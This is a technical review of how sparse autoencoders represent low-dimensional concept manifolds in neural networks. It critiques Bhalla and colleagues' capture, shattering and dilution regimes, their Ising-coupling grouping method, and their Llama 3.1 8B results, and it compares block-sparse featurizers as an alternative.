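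Some codes still have no clear label. The exact code with eight latents on overlapping 90° arcs has a support size of 8 and a spread of 0.40, which places it between codes (a) and (b). Bhalla and colleagues give no cut-off values for spread that would classify it. On a centred line segment, capture by two opposite latents and shattering into two halves are the same code, so they have the same support size and spread.

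Averages across manifolds are harder to interpret than values for one shape. Bhalla and colleagues average both measures over the benchmark's eight types of manifold when they plot how the regimes change with *K*. The embedding dimension *e* ranges from 1 for a segment to 4 for a torus and averages 2.6. If every manifold were captured, the average support size could be 2.6, or about 5 if the SAE used opposite pairs throughout. Dividing each manifold's support size by its own *e* before averaging would make the result easier to compare with capture.

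Support size and receptive-field spread depend only on when latents fire, which may not match the effects of steering them. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that each concept was spread over many latents, while each latent corresponded to at most one concept. Steering a single latent still generally affected many concepts. A latent with a narrow receptive field on one manifold could likewise have much broader effects on the model's output.

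Support size and spread would be most misleading together if the latents they measured had nothing to do with the concept's value. Suppose two latents fire on every prompt because of the fixed wording, while 20 narrow latents divide the concept's circle between them. The narrow latents each fire on 5% of the points and drop out of the support. The two remaining latents give a support size of 2 and a spread of 1, the same as ideal capture of a circle. Calculating restricted R² for those two latents could expose the mistake, because latents with constant activations explain none of the variation around the circle.

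## Telling the regimes apart by which latents fire together

Restricted R², support size and receptive-field spread require a researcher to first choose a concept and collect inputs that contain it, so they can't be used to find a manifold that nobody has thought of. Restricted R² at *n* = *e* is also low for both shattering and dilution. Bhalla and colleagues therefore add a measure that needs only the SAE's codes. They expect the latents of a captured manifold to fire together, those of a shattered one to exclude each other, and those of a diluted one to do some of both.

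### Couplings and fields

Counting how often two latents fire together is not enough. A latent that fires on almost every token will coincide with all the others, and two latents may coincide only because both tend to fire with a third. To separate direct links from indirect ones, Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They first reduce each code to a pattern of on and off, with *sᵢ* = +1 if latent *i* fires and −1 if it doesn't. The model makes the probability of a whole pattern proportional to

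exp(sum of *Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ* over all pairs + sum of *hᵢsᵢ* over all latents)

The field *hᵢ* accounts for how often latent *i* fires overall. The coupling *Jᵢⱼ* is positive if latents *i* and *j* tend to be on or off together once the model has taken every other latent into account, and negative if one tends to be off when the other is on. For a single latent, the formula implies

log-odds that latent *i* fires = 2 × (*hᵢ* + sum of *Jᵢⱼsⱼ* over the other latents)

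Switching latent *j* on changes *sⱼ* from −1 to +1, which adds 4*Jᵢⱼ* to the log-odds. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same number.

Suppose three latents A, B and C have couplings of 0.5 between A and B and between B and C, none between A and C, and all fields at zero. A and C still have a correlation of 0.21, because both are coupled to B. Grouping latents by correlation would link A and C, while a fitted Ising model would give that pair a coupling near zero.

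Conditioning on the other latents can only remove the influence of what those latents represent. *Ising Models with Latent Conditional Gaussian Variables* (Nussbaum and Giesen, 2019) shows that unobserved variables create spurious couplings between the observed ones. A document's topic could create such couplings if no latent in the dictionary tracked it. Conditioning also doesn't help when two concepts are directly associated, as temperatures and seasons are. Their latents may have a real positive coupling even though they belong to different manifolds.

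### Fitting the model

Calculating the exact probability of a pattern requires summing the expression above over every possible pattern, and the 512 latents of the synthetic benchmark have more than 10^154 of them. The usual alternative is to maximise the pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts each latent's state from the states of all the others. Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, do this with a separate logistic regression for each variable and an L1 penalty that sets weak couplings to exactly zero. Bhalla and colleagues fit all the couplings jointly, so that *Jᵢⱼ* and *Jⱼᵢ* are equal throughout.

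They choose the strength of the penalty with the extended Bayesian information criterion, which favours a good fit and few non-zero couplings. Setting its parameter γ to 0 gives the ordinary criterion, and higher values penalise couplings more (Epskamp, 2016). Bhalla and colleagues follow a procedure from psychology, introduced by van Borkulo, Borsboom and colleagues (2014) in *A new method for constructing networks from binary data*, and set γ to 0.5. The procedure's software, documented by van Borkulo and Epskamp (2023) in *Fitting Ising Models Using the ELasso Method*, has a default of 0.25, so the SAE analysis tends to find fewer couplings than it would with the default.

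The size of real dictionaries is a serious problem. An SAE with 512 latents has about 131,000 pairs of latents, and one with 32,768 has 537 million. Ravikumar and colleagues' bound on computing time grows at least with the cube of the number of variables, so it is more than 260,000 times larger for the bigger dictionary.

Mutual exclusion between latents that rarely fire is also hard to detect. With *K* = 64 and 32,768 latents, the average latent fires on one token in 512, so two unrelated latents firing at that rate should coincide by chance about four times in a million tokens. Among 537 million such pairs, roughly 12 million would never coincide in a million tokens, even if none of them excluded each other. Latents ten times rarer would coincide about once in 26 million tokens. Detecting negative couplings, the signature of shattering, therefore takes far more data than detecting positive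 ones.

### Signed cohesion

Signed cohesion summarises the couplings within a group of latents. Each pair counts as +1 if its coupling is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero, and the signed cohesion ρ is the average over all pairs. Bhalla and colleagues combine it with the size of the group:

- **Capture:** the group has about *e* latents and ρ is at least +τ.
- **Shattering:** the group has far more than *e* latents and ρ is at most −τ.
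- **Dilution:** the group has far more than *e* latents and ρ lies between −τ and +τ.

The threshold τ can be anything above 0 and up to 1. Bhalla and colleagues don't recommend a value, and the circle codes show how much depends on it. For these codes, assume that a coupling is positive if the arcs of two latents overlap and negative if they don't. On a ring of *N* latents in which only neighbours overlap, *N* of the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs are positive, which gives

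ρ = (5 − *N*)/(*N* − 1)

The exact codes that reconstruct each point from its two nearest latents have this form, and code (a) is the case *N* = 4. In code (c), each latent overlaps with four others on either side.

| Code | Overlapping pairs | Signed cohesion | Label if τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of an offset circle, 2 latents | 1 of 1 | +1.00 | Capture |
| (a) capture, 4 latents | 4 of 6 | +0.33 | None |
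| (b) shattering, 8 latents | 0 of 28 | −1.00 | Shattering |
| Ring of 8, neighbours overlap | 8 of 28 | −0.43 | Dilution |
| Ring of 24, neighbours overlap | 24 of 276 | −0.83 | Shattering |
| (c) dilution, 24 latents | 96 of 276 | −0.30 | Dilution |

The two rings use the same rule for computing activations, but they get different labels because one has more latents. Lowering τ to 0.3 would label code (a) as capture and the ring of eight as shattering. It would also label code (c), the standard example of dilution here, as shattering, since its exact value is −0.304. Only a τ between 0.304 and 0.333 gives codes (a), (b) and (c) the labels they should have.

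Codes that capture a manifold with opposite pairs of latents have a cohesion of (2*e* − 3)/(2*e* − 1), because the two latents in each pair never fire together. This gives 0.33 for a circle, 0.6 for a sphere, and −1 for a line, which is also the value for perfect shattering.

Some codes fit none of the three categories. If each of code (c)'s 24 latents fired on half of the circle, 264 of the 276 pairs would overlap and the cohesion would be +0.91. Such a code would be heavily redundant, but the rule has no label for a large group with positive couplings. When many latents cover a circle evenly, ρ is close to 4*f* − 1, where *f* is the fraction of the circle on which each latent fires. ρ therefore measures much the same thing as receptive-field spread, but can be computed without knowing where the points lie.

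Whether the assumption about overlapping arcs holds also depends on the data. In code (a), the 0° and 90° latents each fire on half of the circle and fire together on a quarter of it. If one input in twelve contains the circle, as in the benchmark, they fire together twelve times as often as chance would predict, so their coupling is positive. If every input contains the circle, they fire together exactly as often as chance would predict, so their coupling is zero. Only the two opposite pairs then have non-zero couplings, and the cohesion drops from +0.33 to −0.33. The same SAE could therefore get different scores on ordinary text and on prompts that all mention a weekday.

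Because ρ uses only the signs of the couplings, a slightly negative coupling counts as much as complete exclusion. The penalty used in fitting also affects ρ, because every coupling it sets to zero pulls ρ towards zero. If only 12 of the 28 negative couplings in code (b) stayed nonzero, ρ would be −0.43 instead of −1. With too little data, a shattered manifold could look diluted.

### A fixed budget may create negative couplings

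A TopK encoder normally leaves exactly *K* latents active. Suppose we know the state of every latent except two. If *K* of the others are active, both must be off, and if *K* − 2 are active, both must be on. If *K* − 1 are active, exactly one of the two must be on, so the two latents exclude each other perfectly in the only case where the other latents don't determine both their states. This holds for every pair in the dictionary, even if the two latents are unrelated.

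The budget itself therefore probably makes fitted couplings more negative, although this is an inference from how TopK works that Bhalla and colleagues did not test. The fixed budget also means that one of the model's guarantees does not strictly apply. They cite the classical result that a coupling is zero exactly when two latents are independent given all the others, but this result requires every pattern of on and off latents to have a nonzero probability, and under a fixed budget most patterns have zero probability.

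Psychologists have run into a similar problem. In *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score in the Ising model*, Boot, de Ron and colleagues (2025) simulated nine symptoms of depression whose 29 true couplings were all positive. When they kept only the simulated people with at least five symptoms, ordinary fitting produced spurious negative couplings, and larger samples made this more common. Their correction leaves out of the calculation any patterns that the selection rules out. Van Borkulo and Epskamp's software has an option for a minimum total but not for a fixed one.

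The size of the effect in an SAE is hard to guess. The L1 penalty would hide some of it, because reproducing the budget of active latents takes many small couplings and the penalty applies to each one. The effect should be smaller in BatchTopK SAEs, which share one budget across a batch of inputs and so let the number of active latents vary between inputs. Any remaining bias would lower signed cohesion and make captured or diluted groups look more shattered than they are.

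### Finding groups without labels

Signed cohesion describes a group that has already been found. To find groups, Bhalla and colleagues apply the Louvain algorithm, which divides a network into communities with unusually strong links inside them. They use the absolute value of each coupling as the link strength, so latents that exclude each other end up in the same community as readily as latents that fire together. This is necessary for finding a shattered manifold.

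They then look for a sharp spectral gap in each community's codes. A gap means that a few directions account for most of the variation and the rest for very little, as one would expect of a low-dimensional shape.

This check works better for some codes than for others. The circle is always two-dimensional, but a code has one coordinate for each latent, so it can vary in more than two directions. When the circle is present, the two main directions hold 84% of the variance in code (a), 46% in code (c) and 29% in code (b). Code (b) varies equally in seven directions, so the variance doesn't drop after the second. Decoding the group first would avoid this problem, since the reconstructions from all three codes lie in a plane.

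Bhalla and colleagues found something similar when they compared ways of plotting a group of three latents for days and for colours. Projecting the original activation onto the subspace spanned by the latents' decoder directions reproduced the shape more faithfully than using the latents' activations as coordinates or decoding from those latents alone. The projection doesn't depend on when the latents fire, so even two perpendicular latents from code (b) would be enough to show the whole circle.

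On the synthetic benchmark, the couplings formed clean blocks that matched the true manifolds when *K* was about 8 to 16. Decoding from the recovered groups reproduced the shapes of all eight manifold types.

Bhalla and colleagues used a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and *K* = 64, trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Temperature, colours and political bias each formed a separate community. The procedure also found a manifold the researchers had not been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

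The scientific example is the best argument for the method, because no one would have written prompts for it in advance. But Bhalla and colleagues report no steering experiment on this manifold, so it is unclear whether the model uses it. They also don't report how many communities passed the check or how many of those were meaningless. Three of the nine concepts they had test data for appear among the reported successes, and they don't report what happened to the other six. Goodfire describes the results as a "clear success" but doubts that processing an SAE's directions after training is the most efficient approach.

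### Comparing five measures of similarity

One could also group latents by something simpler than Ising couplings. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures:

- the cosine between decoder directions
- the probability that one latent fires given that another does
- the Pearson correlation of the latents' activations
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents coincide with how often they would by chance
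- Ising couplings

They took the top three latents each for colours, days and temperature, and plotted the similarity of every pair under each measure. A good measure should give high values within each concept and low values between concepts. Ising couplings and conditional firing probability separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder cosine and Pearson correlation failed to separate them.

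The failure of decoder cosine makes sense, because two latents for the same circle can be at right angles, just like latents for unrelated concepts. But Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping latents by decoder direction, so cosine can sometimes work.

This was a very small test. Nine latents make 36 pairs, only nine of which are within a concept, and Bhalla and colleagues judged the result from the plots without calculating a score. They also used labels to pick the latents. Separating nine strong latents for three quite different concepts is much easier than finding them among 32,768.

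The test doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the extra effort either, since conditional firing probability did about as well. Conditional firing probability could not have revealed a cleanly shattered manifold, because it is zero for two tiles that never fire together, as it is for many unrelated pairs. Its success therefore suggests that the top latents for each concept overlap, which fits dilution better than shattering.

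Plain correlation can be useful when the latents of interest fire together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) calculated Pearson correlations between latents' on/off codes for a driving model and linked latents whose correlation reached 0.35. This gave four clusters of 27 to 64 latents. The clusters matched the car's intended route and tracked its speed, although the clustering used neither. This method would miss a shattered manifold. If the circle in code (b) appeared in one input in twelve, two of its latents would have a correlation of only −0.01, despite never firing together.

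### Why dilution is the hardest case

Bhalla and colleagues compare capture to a ferromagnet, in which neighbouring atoms align, and shattering to an antiferromagnet, in which they oppose each other. Both states are ordered, with strong couplings of the same sign between every pair of latents in the group, so the absolute couplings form a clear community. A diluted group has positive couplings between latents for the same region and negative ones between latents for distant regions. Couplings at intermediate distances pass through zero, which leaves gaps in the community. In the synthetic benchmark, the block for a single manifold broke into fragments when *K* was high.

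Under the rule, a fragment of a diluted circle could be classified as a captured manifold. Any five neighbouring latents in code (c) overlap with one another, so a community of just those five would have a signed cohesion of +1, and five is only one more than the four latents that code (a) needs. Someone who didn't already know about the circle would have to estimate *e* from the fragment, and five latents that cover part of an arc give little indication of the whole.

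Large groups also need more data. Ravikumar and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct links if the number of samples grows with *d*³ log *p*, where *p* is the number of variables and *d* is the largest number of links any variable has. If every latent in a group is linked to all the others, *d* is 3 for code (a) and 23 for code (c), so the guarantee requires about 450 times as many samples for code (c). This is only a sufficient condition, so less data may be enough in practice. The same condition applies to a circle shattered into 24 tiles.

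Latents with mixed selectivity, which respond to parts of several manifolds, also make grouping harder. They link groups that should be separate, and because Louvain assigns each latent to only one community, the other manifolds it responds to lose that latent. Jerpelea and Ananthram had little success with Ising-style analysis on vision models. They also found that two other ways of grouping latents after training became less accurate when synthetic concepts tended to occur together. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call recovery after training "a workaround, not a solution".

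## What the measures show in synthetic data and in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues applied their measures first to a synthetic benchmark, where they knew what each manifold contributed, and then to Llama 3.1 8B, where these contributions are unknown. They used the benchmark's regimes to interpret the Llama results.

### The benchmark

The 48 manifolds belong to eight types, with six variants of each.

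| Type | Embedding dimension | What differs between variants |
|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | Length |
| Circle | 2 | Radius |
| Flat disk | 2 | Radius |
| Sphere | 3 | Radius |
| Helix | 3 | Pitch |
| Möbius strip | 3 | Width |
| Swiss roll | 3 | Length of the spiral, height |
| Torus | 4 | The two radii |

The researchers centre each shape and rescale it so that the root-mean-square distance of its points from the origin is 1. Without this step, the Swiss rolls, whose raw coordinates reach about 14, would dominate the training loss, and the smallest circles would look like noise. But rescaling also makes all six circles identical, and likewise the spheres, disks and segments, so half of the benchmark consists of four shapes, each repeated six times in different subspaces. The benchmark therefore can't test whether a larger circle needs more tiles than a smaller one.

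Each shape occupies a randomly oriented subspace of the 128-dimensional space, and each input combines four shapes. Bhalla and colleagues generated two million training inputs and trained one TopK SAE with 512 latents for each of nine values of *K* (3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20 and 25). The training loss used the absolute reconstruction error, whereas the calculations earlier in this report use the squared error.

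Every circle and sphere in the benchmark has a fixed radius, a condition that encouraged tiling in the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs of Michaud and colleagues.

The benchmark is also easier than a language model because the embedding dimensions of its 48 manifolds add up to 126, just below the 128 dimensions available. Random subspaces of these sizes are almost certainly independent, so a linear encoder could recover the coordinates of any one manifold exactly, without interference from the other 47. A language model probably represents far more concepts than would fit this way.

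A nearly perfect SAE therefore exists for the benchmark. It would use two opposite latents for each axis of each manifold, 252 in total, which is about half of the dictionary. At most 16 would need to be active at once, for an input containing four tori. With *K* = 16 or higher, this SAE would reconstruct every input almost exactly and capture all 48 manifolds, if capture allows two latents per dimension. Bhalla and colleagues do not discuss this solution, but it means that any dilution at high *K* comes from how the SAEs train rather than from too small a dictionary or budget.

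### A peak near K = 4

Restricted R² peaks near *K* = 4 and falls at smaller and larger values. Bhalla and colleagues call this peak a sweet spot for capture. They also plot support size against receptive-field spread and conclude that raising *K* moves the SAEs from shattering to capture and then to dilution.

The position of the peak is hard to reconcile with capture. The average embedding dimension is 2.6, so four manifolds need an average of 10.5 active latents for an exact reconstruction. Counting the possible combinations of four manifolds shows how often each budget is enough:

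| Budget *K* | Share of inputs with enough active latents |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.008% |
| 8 | 12% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 16 | 100% |

Four active latents are enough only when all four manifolds are line segments, which happens in about one input in 13,000. Otherwise, at least one manifold gets fewer active latents than it has dimensions. If the four latents are shared equally, each manifold gets one, as in a shattered code.

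The circle shows how such a code could still produce a peak. In the table, the SAE's latents are spaced evenly around the circle, and restricted R² is computed with only two perpendicular ones. The table compares codes in which only the nearest latent fires with codes in which the two nearest fire and reconstruct the point exactly.

| Latents on the circle | Restricted R² for two latents, one firing | Restricted R² for two latents, two firing |
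|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 24 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

With the number of latents fixed, letting a second one fire raises restricted R². If the SAE assigned the same latents to each manifold at every budget, restricted R² should therefore keep rising beyond *K* = 4. It can fall if the SAE also uses more latents. Restricted R² drops from 0.41 with four latents and one firing to 0.32 with eight latents and two firing, even though the reconstruction of the circle improves from 82% of the variance to all of it. The measured peak could therefore mark the budget at which the SAE tiles most coarsely.

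The greedy choice of latents and interference between manifolds could also lower the score at larger budgets. At *K* = 3, the score is probably lower because there are fewer active latents than manifolds.

The exact position of the peak is also uncertain. Bhalla and colleagues did not test *K* = 5, and they describe only one SAE for each budget, so we cannot tell how much the scores vary by chance.

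The coupling matrix separates the manifolds most cleanly at *K* = 8 to 16, a range that includes the 10.5 latents an average input needs. This fits the counting argument much better than the peak does. But clean blocks only show that each latent is mostly used for one manifold, and a perfectly shattered manifold would also form a clean block. The two results may therefore describe different properties, with the most compact groups at *K* = 4 and the best separation between groups at *K* = 8 to 16.

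One way to settle this would be to use eight manifolds per input instead of the four used in all the reported tests. An exact reconstruction would then need 21 active latents on average. If the peak moved to about 8, it would be following the number of manifolds, and if it moved much further, it would be following their dimensions.

### Shattered or shared at low K

The label "shattered" doesn't fit the low-*K* SAEs perfectly, because their latents are also shared across manifolds, which would normally make receptive fields look wider.

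The positions of the four points in an input are independent of one another, so a latent that fires because of a sphere fires no matter where the circle's point is. Its spread on the circle is therefore close to 1, compared with 0.20 for a latent in the shattered code (b).

A latent shared by two manifolds can still be narrow on each if its direction lies between a point on one and a point on the other. An SAE with *K* = 3 could benefit from such latents, because it has to represent four manifolds with three active latents. But 48 manifolds form 1,128 pairs, and each pair has many combinations of positions, so 512 latents could cover only a small fraction of these combinations.

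Averages of support size and spread can't distinguish these possibilities, so it seems safer to say that the SAE has too few active latents at *K* = 3 than that it has shattered the manifolds.

The size of the dictionary limits how far dilution can go. If no two manifolds shared a latent, the 48 manifolds would have an average of 10.7 latents each, about four times the average embedding dimension. Without sharing, the tenfold excess that Bhalla and colleagues associate with dilution would take about 1,260 latents for the whole benchmark, so an average support of that size would require a lot of sharing. The large supports in the high-*K* SAEs could therefore come partly from latents shared between manifolds, and only partly from redundant latents for a single manifold.

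### The SAEs trained on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text. They used five designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty, and Matryoshka. Matryoshka is a version of BatchTopK that arranges its latents in nested groups, so that the first ones also serve as a smaller dictionary. The dictionaries have 32,768 or 65,536 latents.

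They list 25 of these SAEs and analyse only those that explain more than 85% of the variance in the activations. By their reported figures, 16 meet this threshold.

| Sparsity setting | SAEs trained | SAEs above 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| *K* = 64 | 6 | 3 |
| *K* = 128 | 8 | 5 |
| *K* = 256 | 6 | 6 |
| L1 penalty | 5 | 2 |

The threshold favours large budgets. Of the 14 remaining SAEs with a set budget, 11 have *K* = 128 or 256. Large budgets lead to dilution in the synthetic benchmark, so this selection makes dilution more likely to appear in the average. The most natural follow-up experiment would be to test an SAE with *K* = 16, which might capture concepts better, but it would probably explain too little of the variance to be included.

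Among the SAEs with an L1 penalty and 65,536 latents, the one with the strongest penalty explains 0.961 of the variance, while those with weaker penalties explain 0.867 and 0.844. This is odd because a stronger penalty should make reconstruction worse. The 0.961 may be a misprint, or that SAE may use far more latents per input than the others. That SAE is one of only two L1 SAEs that pass the threshold.

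### Nine concepts and one average curve

The researchers tested nine concepts. They took each activation at the last token, so the final words of the input are important.

| Concept | Inputs | Shape | End of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | About 900 | Bowl | "color" |
| Temperature | 150 | Line | "outside" |
| Age | 99 | Line | "years old." |
| Geography | About 4,000 | Tree | "the country of" |
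| Day | 420 | Circle | The day |
| Year | 199 | Helix | The year |
| Formality | 1,000 | Line | Varies |
| Sentence length | 5,000 | Line | Varies |
| Political bias | Varies | One-dimensional | Varies |

The main result is that restricted R², averaged over the concepts and SAE designs, rises as the researchers keep more latents and levels off only when the number kept is well above the embedding dimensions of the shapes. They conclude that the SAEs do not devote a compact group of latents to each concept. Plots of individual concepts are consistent with this. A few principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, reproduce each shape smoothly, while SAE latents reproduce it one local piece at a time.

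The average curve is weaker evidence than it seems, because the slowest concept determines where it levels off. Suppose eight of the nine concepts reached a score of 0.9 with two latents, while the ninth rose steadily and reached 0.9 only with 50. The average would be 0.80 at two latents and would keep rising until 50, even though two latents were enough for eight of the concepts. Geography could plausibly be a slow concept, since a branching tree of countries has no obvious small embedding dimension. A separate curve for each concept would show whether one or two concepts account for the late rise.

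The comparison with principal components also favours the components, because they were fitted to the activations for the concept in question and their coefficients can be negative. The SAEs learned from general text, and their latents can only add to the reconstruction. Even code (a), which captures the circle with four latents, would add it piece by piece, with each latent contributing on one half of the circle.

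### Years, days and tuning curves

Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of the top ten latents in each SAE against the year. In most of the SAEs, the top ten include latents for the last digit and the decade. The researchers compare the plots to the tuning curves of neurons and take the plots as evidence that the latents tile the manifold.

Another explanation for the last-digit latents is Llama 3's tokenizer, which splits digits into groups of at most three, so 1987 becomes "198" followed by "7". The prompt ends with the year, so the recorded activation belongs to the token "7". A latent that fires for 1977, 1987 and 1997 may simply respond to that token, in which case it would be little evidence of how the SAE represents time.

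Digit and decade latents also fit neither form of tiling well. Ten latents for the final digit and about 20 for the decade could identify all 199 years, with two latents active for each year. The years 1987 and 1988 would share a decade latent, and 1987 and 1997 would share a digit latent. In a diluted code, overlap fades as two points move apart along the manifold, whereas with digit and decade latents it would return every ten years.

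The helix may combine two concepts. If it turns once every ten years, it is the sum of a circle for the last digit and a line for the passage of time. The last digit and the decade are almost independent across 199 consecutive years, so the helix could fail the test that Engels and colleagues use to exclude combinations of simpler concepts. An SAE with separate latents for the digit and the decade would then be separating two concepts correctly. Bhalla and colleagues don't report the helix's period, so this remains a possibility.

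For days of the week, the researchers sampled points in the three-dimensional space where the circle lies, passed them through each SAE, and coloured each point by its most active latent. In the resulting map, different latents cover different days. TopK SAEs divide the space by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty divide it with flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues had predicted from the designs' assumptions about concepts.

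Such a map shows differences between SAE designs well but shows less about the regime, because colouring each point by its most active latent divides the space into separate regions even when many latents are active at every point. For example, code (c), which dilutes the circle across 24 overlapping latents, would appear as 24 separate arcs.

The day prompts also end with the name of the day, so a latent for Monday might respond to the word itself. Gupta and colleagues found little evidence that Llama uses the arcs between days. If the days are effectively seven separate values arranged in a circle, one latent per day is a sensible way to encode them, and calling it a shattered continuum would be misleading.

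Colour, temperature and sentence length are better test cases. The colour prompts give a hex code and end with "color", so the last token is the same for every hue. Temperature prompts always end with "outside", and no single word states a sentence's length. Bhalla and colleagues describe the latents for hue and sentence length as having mixed selectivity. Goodfire describes cold and heat latents, which are consistent with either tiling or a captured line. The number of latents between those extremes, and how much they overlap, would better distinguish the two.

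### How strong the case for dilution is

Bhalla and colleagues cite three observations in support of dilution: the late plateau in restricted R², the overlapping tuning curves, and a mixture of positive and negative couplings within groups of latents. The first is the best evidence against compact capture. The other two are needed to distinguish dilution from shattering, but they are less complete. Bhalla and colleagues do not report signed cohesion, spread, or support size (in the sense they used for the benchmark) for any group in Llama. Their wording also varies, as they refer to a "shattering effect" when they introduce the tuning curves.

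The restricted R² curve is also hard to interpret because the researchers do not say what target they used for Llama. Any variation in that target that is unrelated to the concept could make the curve rise slowly, even for a captured concept.

Comparing the curve with one from a weaker dictionary would help to interpret it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The Llama study includes no such control. If partly random dictionaries gave a similar curve, the late plateau would be weak evidence about how training affects concepts, but if they needed many more latents, the trained SAEs would look more compact than the word "dilution" suggests.

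Despite these reservations, some form of tiling in Llama seems likely. The budgets are generous, the latents the researchers examined respond to limited regions, and nothing in the SAEs' training rewards compact groups. There is much weaker evidence that dilution, specifically, is the usual regime. Goodfire states in its summary that SAEs trained on "actual neural network representations" show dilution, but the language-model evidence comes from one layer of one model.

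### Related evidence from other models

Later work supports parts of this picture but does not repeat the Llama study. Fel and colleagues built another synthetic test that mixes curved manifolds with single-direction concepts. With an ordinary TopK SAE, the unit that best predicted each concept's presence reached an R² of about 0.53, compared with 0.99 for an ideal decomposition. This confirms that an ordinary SAE can fail to isolate a manifold even when the true answer is known. The score can't be compared directly with restricted R² in the earlier benchmark, because it includes single-direction concepts, which are much easier for an SAE.

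A similar pattern appears in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies SAEs to AlphaEarth, a model that represents places on Earth as vectors. The SAEs split the main directions of variation into pieces, and a single latent covers only one end of a direction because its activation can't be negative. For example, one latent for northern forests covers one end of the first principal component. On its own, this split is what we would expect when two opposite latents capture a line. The paper also describes three latents for woody vegetation in different regions, which looks more like tiling, although the concept could differ between continents.

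Evidence from text-embedding models counts partly against heavy tiling. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that each concept has a single direction and predicts that larger SAEs should keep the latents of smaller ones while adding rarer concepts. Under heavy tiling, a larger dictionary would instead divide each manifold more finely and replace broad latents with narrow ones. In SAEs trained on two embedding models, about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents.

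That seems inconsistent with most latents being tiles that keep shrinking as the dictionary grows. A minority of latents could still tile a few common manifolds, since the matching covers the whole dictionary and the other 30% had no such consistent match. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem also requires every combination of features, up to the sparsity limit, to occur in the inputs. Mutually exclusive values, such as different days that never share an activation, would break this condition, so the theorem can't show whether a circle of days is one two-dimensional concept or seven separate directions. Tracking the latents for one concept, such as temperature, across the same range of dictionary sizes would test the tiling account more directly.

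## Dictionaries built from groups of directions

If SAEs tile manifolds because each latent has only one direction, a dictionary whose units have several directions should capture the same manifolds. Several papers from 2026 introduce such dictionaries and compare them with SAEs.

### How a block-sparse featurizer works

A block-sparse featurizer (BSF), the design that Fel and colleagues introduced in *Structuring Sparsity*, divides its code into blocks of *b* numbers, and each block has *b* decoder directions. With *b* = 2, an active block adds

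z₁d₁ + z₂d₂

to the reconstruction. Unlike an ordinary SAE's activations, these numbers can be negative, so a block can reach every point in its subspace instead of only a cone. The encoder also keeps or drops each block as a whole, according to its norm, √(z₁² + z₂²). The sparsity budget *K* therefore counts blocks.

On the unit circle, a block with directions at 0° and 90° reconstructs the point at angle θ exactly, with coefficients cos θ and sin θ. It meets the formal definition of capture with two directions, where code (a) needed four latents. The norm of the coefficients is 1 at every angle, so it gives no incentive to switch the block off anywhere on the circle, whereas an L1 penalty is higher between the two directions than along them.

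The norm measures how strongly a concept is present, and the position within the block gives its value. The axes inside a block are arbitrary, because rotating the directions and the numbers together changes neither the reconstruction nor the norm. Fel and colleagues therefore interpret a block by looking for the directions in which its contributions vary most.

They propose three variants:

- The Vanilla BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the *K* blocks with the largest norms.
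- The Grassmannian BSF also keeps the top *K* blocks, but the directions within each block must be perpendicular, and the encoder reuses them with one learned scaling factor.
- The Group Lasso BSF shrinks every block's norm by a learned threshold and drops the blocks that reach zero. Its loss includes a penalty on the norms, and the number of active blocks can vary.

### Recovering known manifolds

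Fel and colleagues tested the three variants on their synthetic mix of curved manifolds and single-direction concepts. The mix has 128 factors, half line segments and half curved, in a 128-dimensional space. Each input is the sum of one point from each of four factors. The factors' embedding dimensions total 237, so their subspaces have to overlap, unlike those in the benchmark of Bhalla and colleagues.

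The score for each factor, per-block R², works like restricted R² but keeps only the block whose firing best predicts the factor's presence. For comparison, the researchers trained a TopK SAE and let it use as many latents as the factor's embedding has dimensions. An oracle that knew the active factors' subspaces scored 0.99.

Two other groups have since run versions of this test. Chang and Krutsylo used Goodfire's released code, and Jerpelea and Ananthram trained only the Grassmannian variant.

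| Dictionary | Fel and colleagues | Chang and Krutsylo | Jerpelea and Ananthram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF | 0.93–0.97 | 0.97 | – |
| Grassmannian BSF | 0.93–0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Group Lasso BSF | 0.93–0.97 | 0.93 | – |
| SAE | 0.53 | – | 0.36 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the block sizes and training settings differ. Fel and colleagues report each method at its best setting from a sweep, which may be why their Grassmannian result is the highest. Still, every BSF did much better than the SAEs.

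The SAE that Fel and colleagues used is a Vanilla BSF with *b* = 1, so its codes can also be negative. The ceiling of 0.75 for two non-negative latents on a circle therefore does not apply, and the cone limit alone can't explain the score of 0.53. A single signed latent can represent a line segment. If the SAE recovered all 64 segments perfectly, its average on the curved manifolds would be only about 0.06. Some of this shortfall could come from how the researchers chose the latents, as with restricted R².

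Giving each unit several directions is not enough either. Fel and colleagues tested MFA, which has multi-dimensional units but treats each activation as coming from one unit rather than a sum of several. It scored 0.38, and 0.88 once they added the contributions of several units. SMixAE's score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 when they allowed fully signed codes and selected blocks by norm for each input. They made both changes at once, so the effect of the signs alone is unclear.

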